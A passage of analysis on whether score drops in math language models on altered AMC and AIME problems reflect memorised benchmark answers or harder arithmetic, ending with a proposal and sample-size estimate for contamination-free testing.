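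Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can still use a memorised method. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the drops they found to contamination, especially in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose AMC score fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on the loose measure. This is plausible, but harder arithmetic could cause a similar drop.

The four stronger models all lost more on the 2025 problems (6 to 7 points) than on the 2024 problems (3 to 5 points). If memorisation were the main cause, the 2024 drops should have been larger, because those problems had been online for a year longer and their original scores would have been more inflated. This suggests that memorised answers aren't the main cause of these models' losses, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the 2025 templates may just have produced harder versions.

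A tester could avoid the problem by applying Golikov and colleagues' 13 transformations to problems from a competition held after the models' training data was collected. This would take little effort, since the software works on any problems written in the same markup. Finding enough new problems would be harder. Under the assumptions used for the error estimate above, an unpaired comparison would need about 430 problems to confirm a 3-point gap between two models, and AIME adds only 30 a year.
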